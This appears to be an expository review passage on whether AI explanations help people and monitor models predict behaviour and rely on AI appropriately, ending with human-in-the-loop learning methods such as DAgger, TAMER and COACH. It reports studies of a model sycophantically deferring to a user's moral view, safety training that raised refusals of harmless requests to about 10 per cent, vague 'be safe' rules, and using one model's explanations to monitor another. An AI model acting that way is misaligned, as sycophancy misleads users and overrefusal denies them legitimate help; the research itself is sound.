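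The result depends on which related questions the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues object to one of Chen's examples, in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader can't predict the model's answer from its explanation, even a faithful one, without also knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

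### When the reader is another language model

To avoid this problem, Mayne and colleagues took their related cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon resign, or whether a self-driving car should swerve. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. They tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The readers were five other language models, mostly smaller, and no people took part.

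The readers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which is a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. The normalised gain also varied widely by subject and was 43 per cent for predicting diabetes but only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas. About 15 per cent of the smallest model's explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that they led all five readers to the wrong prediction, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for the leading models. Among the commercial models, larger ones did not consistently give better explanations, so we can't assume that their successors give better ones.

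Some models give different answers when asked the same question twice, which makes them impossible to predict perfectly, but this explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain was 36 per cent, whereas a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 78 per cent.

It is harder to tell whether the explanations helped because they described the model or because they described the problem. An explanation that chest pain and age suggest heart disease might help a reader predict the answer of any competent model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3, had written for the same answer. The GPT-5 models had a normalised gain of 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. In the other four families the difference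 was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They may be right, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of what readers learned was a sensible way to think about the case, which these models largely share.

Even the remaining tenth is in dispute. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on identical records of how one of them behaved, then tested how well each predicted that model's behaviour in new cases. They did this with each model as the target, and neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because these models answered yes-or-no questions after training and did not write explanations.

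### When the reader is a person

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question that GPT-4 had answered, predicted its answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The volunteers then did the same with GPT-4's explanation available. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38.

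Accuracy rose by about 5 per cent on the normalised scale. The study scored 700 predictions in each round, so people made roughly 14 more correct predictions with the explanations, a difference small enough to be chance. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample limits what they can conclude about small effects. Confidence rose much more. Part of that rise may come from seeing the same question twice, but by the end people felt close to certain even though they were wrong more than a third of the time.

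The effect varied with the kind of follow-up question. Explanations helped most when the follow-up added a relevant fact to the original question, raising prediction accuracy from 76 to 82 per cent. People did worst when the follow-up reversed an assumption, for example by asking about a French president after a question about the king of France. They predicted 36 per cent of those answers correctly without explanations and 40 per cent with them, both below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

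The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. For example, one volunteer used a remark about free school lunches for eligible pupils to work out what GPT-4 would say about how many pupils are guaranteed a lunch. Explanations helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they had not covered. Irrelevant details could also be persuasive. One volunteer relied on a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs to predict an answer about police officers, although the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer.

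### Why people and language models may gain differently

Hong and Roth also gave the test to two language models. The stronger model gained about 15 percentage points from explanations and the weaker one about 30, compared with 2 for the volunteers. The tasks differed, so these results do not show that language models use explanations better than people do. The models received explanations from three different systems, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The models could also answer that the material did not support a prediction, whereas the volunteers had to guess every time. Some of the models' gain may therefore come from attempting more questions once they had an explanation.

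Without explanations, the language models tended to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Another part of the improvement came from explanations weakening this tendency, especially when the first answer had been wrong. In those cases, predictions of a repeated answer fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on follow-up questions that other language models had written. On the same kinds of question, the volunteers' overall accuracy changed little, by between −2 and +1 points.

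A language model may also share the explained system's background knowledge and habits of phrasing, which would help it fill in what an explanation leaves out. A person may skim, or may answer from their own knowledge even when told to predict the machine. None of these experiments distinguishes between these possibilities, but they do give a reason not to use language models in place of people. On the questions that the volunteers answered, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about half for coin tosses.

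The results of Mayne and colleagues give a developer who uses one language model to monitor another some reason to show the monitor the other model's explanations. A bank that wants its customers to predict its loan model's decisions would still have to test the explanations on customers.

### Which explanations help most

Feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP produce scores, which are hard to compare fairly with the prose explanations a language model writes. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) put both kinds of explanation into words. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The attribution method MExGen altered parts of each passage to find which ones most influenced the answer, and a template turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The models also wrote their own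 reasons, either as a chain of thought or after answering. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

The table shows how much each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, across the three models.

| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
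| The most influential sentence and word together | 8 to 9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The attribution, reworded by a language model | about 2 |
| The most influential word alone | −1 to 1 |

Attributions that a language model had reworded into smoother prose were much less useful than the plain template containing a whole sentence. Single words were nearly useless because they had lost their context.

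The chains of thought improved predictions partly by supplying facts about the passage. One passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine, and the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give a date. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentioned no Eastern office, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The same fact would help in predicting how any careful reader would respond. When Hong and Roth used Llama 3's chains of thought to predict the other two models, the gain was still 18 points, compared with 24 for Llama 3 itself, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama 3.

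The ranking also depends on the task. In the earlier experiment with yes-or-no questions, reasons written after the answer helped the language-model readers slightly more than chains of thought did.

All of these tests use questions that researchers chose in advance. Karvonen and colleagues looked instead for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case a user wanted help with an animation script, and the model Gemma 3 wrote that a function in it would return numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs had evidently misled Gemma, because it made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when they were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An automated system carried out thousands of investigations like this one, editing the prompt each time to see whether the behaviour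 changed.

The researchers then tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could better predict the effect of such edits with the help of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions or lists of concepts. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had deliberately trained a model to hide a quirk. A planted quirk tends to show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt.

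In one example where the tools went wrong, a user asked about the goals that people set on Twitch, a live-streaming site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. A tool's descriptions of Gemma's activity referred to famous streamers, so Claude concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. In fact Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but for the tool that writes free-form descriptions, only 0.6 per cent of successful edits came with an explicit statement that one caused the other. Hong and Roth's volunteers had similar difficulty when an explanation gave them details but no rule to apply.

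### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

If explanations often fail to predict behaviour, developers can train models to give more predictive ones by rewarding successful predictions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when a second model could use the first model's chain of thought to predict its answer to an altered question. Some alterations removed a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, while others were ordinary variations, such as asking for the least instead of the most.

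Training raised a score for detecting the influence of planted hints by about 35 points. The score falls when the reader misses a hint that changed the answer or blames one that did not. With ordinary variations, predictions improved by only about 2 points. Training roughly doubled the score for hints in favour of an answer, but had little effect for hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect.

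In one of their examples, a user asked the model whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and added that they thought it was not. Before training, the model agreed with the user and called the act minor. After training, it wrote that it would normally judge the act unacceptable but would adjust its answer to fit the user's view, and then gave the same answer as before. From this explanation, a reader could predict that the model would answer differently without the user's remark, but the model still deferred to the user, which many people would object to.

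Training can also raise the score without improving the explanation. In two of the four experiments with ordinary variations, the model's answers changed and became easier to predict, even for a reader who did not see its reasoning.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects. In their main experiment, a model writes a rule for how it handles a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. It also responds to a request from that category without seeing the rule. Copies of the model, prompted to take different ethical viewpoints, then score how well the response fits the rule. "Explanation training" uses the score to adjust the rules, and "behaviour training" uses it to adjust the responses. The hospital robot faced the same choice between correcting the nurse's idea of its route and taking a route she expects.

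They first tried explanation training on a task where they could check the answers exactly. A language model learned to imitate tosses of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of the coins, it had seen only tosses, and it stated their biases inaccurately even though its imitated tosses were roughly right. Explanation training rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own tosses. On ten coins it had not practised on, the R² between its stated biases and those shown by its own tosses rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit.

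In the experiment with rules, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's rules. Before training, the normalised gain was −0.09, meaning that the rules made Gemini's predictions slightly less accurate. Explanation training raised the gain to 0.81. Behaviour training cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful material out of the model from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but its normalised gain was −0.29. If Gemini had been right 70 per cent of the time without the rules, a gain of −0.29 would mean that reading them reduced its accuracy to about 61 per cent. Combining the two kinds of training gave a gain of 0.66, and 3.5 per cent of such attempts succeeded.

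The rules remained misleading even after the model was trained to follow them. Pres and colleagues point out that this behaviour training does little to improve the rules themselves, which remain vague. The copies of the model that scored its responses may have interpreted a vague rule differently from Gemini. Whether an explanation matches behaviour therefore depends on who reads it, and in this experiment every reader was a language model. Behaviour training also increased the share of ordinary, harmless requests that the model refused from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

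A model can also behave badly even when its explanation closely matches what it does. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others, and says so. A historian who asked it about a wartime bomb could predict the refusal and still object to it.

Training doesn't always produce better explanations, either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain behaviour the researchers had found in real conversations. The explanations helped weaker readers but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Pres and colleagues found that, without safeguards, their model's explanations tended to be too vague, settling on the principle "be safe" for every kind of request. Almost any response can pass as consistent with that principle, so a user who reads it still can't tell which requests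 the model will refuse.

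## Do explanations help people know when to rely on a machine?

A loan officer needs to tell which of the bank model's recommendations to follow and which to overrule, but she doesn't have to predict them all. Explanations are supposed to help by giving her reasons she can judge, so that she accepts the advice only if they make sense.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is an action, such as accepting its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that one can occur without the other. The officer may distrust the model but have to use it, or she may trust it because it usually agrees with her, without ever checking whether it is right. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show whether people rely on a system in the right cases. To find that out, researchers have to compare each piece of advice with the correct answer.

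| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Let p be the share of cases in which the advice is right, a the share of right advice that the person follows, and r the share of wrong advice that she replaces with the right answer. Her accuracy is then

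p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose the model is right about 80 applications in 100. An officer who always follows it also gets 80 right. If she instead catches 10 of its 20 mistakes but overrules 10 of its good recommendations, she still gets 80 right. To do better than the model, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces. An explanation that only makes her more likely to agree leads her to accept more good recommendations but catch fewer mistakes, and the two effects may cancel out.

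### Reasons to agree

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve the decisions people make with an AI's help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help about 75 per cent. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their score, but the AI would still have done better alone.

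Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a written argument for an LSAT answer.

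People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in every version of the experiment. But explanations did not significantly improve results compared with just showing the AI's confidence. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how explanations can lead people to follow wrong advice. If the AI highlights only the words that support its verdict, a reader may stop at a positive opening sentence and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting the evidence for both verdicts made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but their overall accuracy was lower than with one-sided highlights. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this brought no significant improvement either.

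### The effort of checking

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely study each explanation. Instead they form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. If so, better explanations won't help much unless people have a reason to read them.

They tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how much they would reduce carbohydrates and how similar they would taste. One group had no AI. Two groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these was also warned when the AI was unsure. The other three groups used designs meant to make people think first, which the researchers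 call cognitive forcing. One group had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and the third had to click a button to request it.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably choose one that encourages overreliance. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a bank that adopted such a design might help the officers who needed it least.

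*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) treats the same behaviour as less of a failing, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, a total of 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking them took less effort than solving the maze, and higher pay for correct answers reduced it too. This may explain some of the earlier disappointing results. Someone who wants to check the highlighted words in a beer review still has to read the review, so the highlights save no work.

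An experiment with language models fits this account. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. They varied whether each answer was right, included an explanation, and included links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones.

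Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers without any explanation. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but they need outside knowledge to detect a false explanation that is fluent and consistent. As models improve, they may make fewer of the mistakes that are easy to spot.

### Explanations written by language models

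Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They asked 27 students to solve up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students chose an answer, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a passage written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the regions that had influenced a different network.

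The students were right 37.0 per cent of the time unaided, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after reading its explanation. The one-point drop after the explanation is small enough to be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the students answered correctly about a third of the time, both before and after reading its explanation. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

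The same researchers obtained a very different result with LSAT questions. They divided 80 students into four groups and gave each student ten questions, of which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only ChatGPT-5's answers, and the others also saw its estimated probabilities, explanations by human experts, or its own explanations.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice followed (%) | Wrong advice corrected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
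|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Expert explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| The AI's own explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its good advice and corrected more of its mistakes. They were the only group to beat the 60 per cent they would have scored by copying every answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem, whereas a reader has to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This fits the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because everything a reader needs to check an LSAT argument is on the page. But each group had only 20 students, who all answered the same ten questions. The expert explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, which had a much larger sample and found no such benefit on LSAT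 questions.

Companies could also prompt a language model to make its explanations more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people, who judged from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, with either no explanation or one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on their group.

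None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase seems to have come largely from cases where the AI was wrong. Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing, but it did slow their decisions. About 30 per cent of participants outperformed the AI when they saw no explanation or a neutral one, compared with about 23 per cent in the two persuasive groups, though this difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers compared its explanations with those of newer models. They did not expect a very different result, but they did not test the newer models' explanations on people.

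### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average 2.3 points lower.

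On average, people using AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95 per cent interval for the effect size, g, −0.39 to −0.07), but they did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). Researchers call the first comparison synergy and the second augmentation. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same design for different tasks. People scored 81 per cent at identifying birds, the AI 73 and the two together 90. People scored 55 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at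 a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI makes mistakes. Their re-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (first appeared in December 2025), shows that the typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

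When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31). When they had both, it was positive (g = 0.30), but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference without explanations. This suggests that explanations become useful once people have seen which kinds tend to accompany mistakes. A loan officer who learns that the loan model is often wrong when its explanation mentions a short credit history can look out for that reason.

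The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 comparisons involved both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback, so the tasks may account for the difference. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, but the explanations still didn't improve accuracy. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, or the profiles may have contained no clue to when GPT-4o would be wrong. Berger and colleagues accept that feedback helps only where such clues exist.

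The 2024 analysis mostly covered systems older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35), although the second result is based on only 171 comparisons.

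This time, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002). Augmentation compares people using AI only with people working alone, so if the AI is better than they are, an explanation can raise their score simply by leading them to follow the AI more often, as in the experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised. The result therefore may not contradict the earlier finding. The paper reports no similar link between explanations and synergy. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

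### Advice that agrees and advice that corrects

A system is most useful when it corrects a person's mistakes, but people may stop listening to a system that keeps contradicting them. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turn this tension into a mathematical model. They assume that a person who feels confident keeps her own answer whatever the AI recommends. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with probability

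1 − (share of her confident answers that the AI contradicts)

Suppose the officer is right half the time when she is unsure. Model A is right in 90 per cent of those cases but contradicts 40 per cent of her confident judgements, so she follows it 60 per cent of the time. Her accuracy in the unsure cases is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Model B is right in only 80 per cent of the unsure cases but contradicts 5 per cent of her confident judgements, so she follows it 95 per cent of the time and her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.785. Model B helps her more, even though it is less accurate, because she follows it more often.

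Amin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single model generally can't be best at both jobs. They propose training one model to imitate people's judgements where people feel confident, and another to give correct answers where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident.

They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated the decisions using real people's accuracy and confidence. Simulated people scored 65.1 per cent alone, 69.1 with an ordinary AI and 75.1 with the pair of models. But the pair of models scored 82.6 per cent alone, so adding simulated users made its results worse, which is consistent with the pooled experiments.

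The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that confident people never change their minds, in which case contradicting them can only reduce their trust in the system. But in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82 per cent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36 per cent of the time when it was highest. People are harder to correct when they feel sure, but they can still be corrected, and their confident mistakes may be the ones that most need it.

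Users might also object to the design. The officer probably expects the system to give its best judgement of each application. If she learned that one of its two models was trained to repeat what people like her think, she would have reason to discount its agreement, and would then lose the trust it was meant to build.

### What the law assumes

The European Union's AI Act, which also restricts emotion recognition at work, relies on people being able to use information about AI systems. It classes some uses as high-risk, including judging whether individuals are creditworthy. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay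 aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 86 covers most of the listed high-risk uses. It gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. For a credit decision, the bank would have to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

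These duties are not all in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the original act set its start date at 2 August 2026. But it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it is uncertain how much applicants can use it before December 2027.

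Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, disputes the assumption behind rules like Article 14. After surveying 41 such policies, he concludes that most research shows people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. He adds that these rules can do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a faulty system because a human will check it, and when it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the human. Green proposes requiring agencies to show first that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan, and then to submit that case to public review.

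The best reply is that these experiments test a weak form of oversight. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and few experiments of any kind let people learn from their mistakes. In the 2024 analysis, people did improve on the AI when they were better than it at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if she prevents a few disastrous errors. The act also requires organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so it does not rely on explanations alone.

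This reply supports oversight by capable people under good conditions, which the loan officer may not have. The bank learns whether approved applicants repaid their loans, but never whether refused applicants would have repaid theirs. She therefore gets no feedback on wrongful refusals, the errors Article 86 is most likely to reveal.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, the refused applicant knows her own circumstances and has a strong reason to check the explanation. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, both should make her more likely to find a mistake. She can look at her statement if the bank writes that she missed a payment in March, but she has no way to check a claim that the model gave her application a low overall score.

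## How does human feedback change what a machine learns?

If a loan applicant finds a mistake in the bank's explanation of its decision, the bank may change that decision. The loan model will still treat the next applicant as before, unless somebody uses the correction to retrain it. Human-in-the-loop learning makes such corrections part of training. The methods differ mainly in what a person supplies, which may be a label for an example, a better action, a signal of approval or a choice between two outputs.

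### Labels for examples the system selects

Suppose the bank has 50,000 old, unassessed applications and one experienced officer who can judge 20 an hour. If she labels a random sample, she will spend most of her time on easy cases that the model already gets right. Active learning, which Lazaros and colleagues date to the 1990s, lets the training algorithm choose which cases she labels. The main idea, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), is that an algorithm can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels if it chooses the data it learns from.

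IEEE's *Active learning* describes the most common arrangement, in which the algorithm ranks a pool of unlabelled examples, sends the top few to a person to label, retrains the model with the new labels, and repeats. By default it ranks examples by how uncertain the model is about them. If the model gives one loan applicant a 97 per cent chance of repaying and another 51 per cent, the algorithm sends the second application to the loan officer. Some algorithms invent examples instead of taking them from a pool, but people can't always make sense of them.

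This saves work only if the model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. A model that confidently refuses everyone from one postcode won't send those applications to the officer, so she can't object to the refusals.

### Corrections of actions

Unlike a loan decision, each action a robot takes determines the situation it meets next. Suppose the hospital robot learns to steer by copying a porter who drives it by remote control. The porter never lets it drift towards a wall, so the recordings don't show how to steer away from one. When the robot makes a small mistake and drifts towards a wall, it is in a situation its training data don't cover, so it will probably make another mistake.

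*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how fast such errors can multiply. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert met, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1 in 100, a policy could make 100 mistakes in 100 steps, rather than the one we might hope for.

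Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects corrections in the situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a policy to copy her actions.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert gives the action she would have taken in each situation it reaches.
3. The algorithm adds these corrections to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and goes back to step 2.

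If the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake, the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T².

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert on a racing game whose track floats in space. When they trained a policy only on the expert's laps, extra laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program, the policy that copied it often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its play included no examples of what to do right next to one. The policy trained with DAgger met those situations in later rounds and learned to get free.

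DAgger is demanding because the expert has to give the right action for situations she would never have got into herself. Many people who can't do this can still tell when a machine is doing badly.

### Live approval and disapproval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a method in which a human trainer watches a machine and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing buttons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may come long after the action that earned it, so the machine learns to choose actions that lead to the largest total reward over time. Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer already considers an action's later effects when judging it. A machine using TAMER therefore only has to predict the trainer's signal for each available action and choose the action with the highest prediction.

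The algorithm predicts the signal Ĥ(s, a) that the trainer will give for action a in situation s. When she gives a signal h, the algorithm adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error h − Ĥ(s, a). When she gives no signal, it leaves Ĥ unchanged, because she may have looked away. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to deep neural networks that work from screen images. Because people take time to react, it applies each signal to what the machine did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

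Training of this kind can be very quick. In *TAMER*, an earlier paper about Tetris, Knox and Stone (2008) report that their system cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. Warnell and colleagues needed 15 minutes of feedback to train a system that played the Atari game Bowling better than people did. Trainers can therefore teach a skill they don't have, provided they can recognise it.

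TAMER treats each signal as a judgement of the action alone, regardless of the machine's earlier behaviour. Knox and Stone suspected this was not quite right, because trainers probably raise their standards as the machine improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the idea with online participants, who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. The participants rated each step from −50, for punishments such as scolding, to 50, for praise and treats.

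In the last of three rounds, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. People whose dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden cells gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among people whose dog had taken the roundabout route all along, and −10.8 among people whose dog had previously taken the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a second method, COACH, around this result. It interprets a signal as how much better or worse an action is than the machine's current behaviour, a quantity known in reinforcement learning as the advantage:

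A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total expected from following the current policy. Suppose the hospital robot can take three routes, worth 2, 5 and 9 points. When it nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3. Once it nearly always takes the best route, the middle one's advantage is 5 − 9 = −4. A nurse can therefore praise the robot for taking the middle route early on and scold it for the same choice after it has improved, without contradicting herself. In COACH, approval makes the recent action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

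TAMER and COACH respond differently to weak praise. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward, because that single reward had lowered the reward TAMER predicted for staying below what it predicted for moving. With COACH, any approval would have strengthened the robot's tendency to stay.

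The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three of them with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the comparison doesn't show how well nurses would do. COACH also relies on the trainer's mental model of the robot. Its mathematics assumes feedback based on the robot's policy, which she can only estimate by watching. A nurse who hasn't noticed that the robot now prefers the best route may keep praising the middle one and make the robot's behaviour worse.

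### Turning choices into rewards

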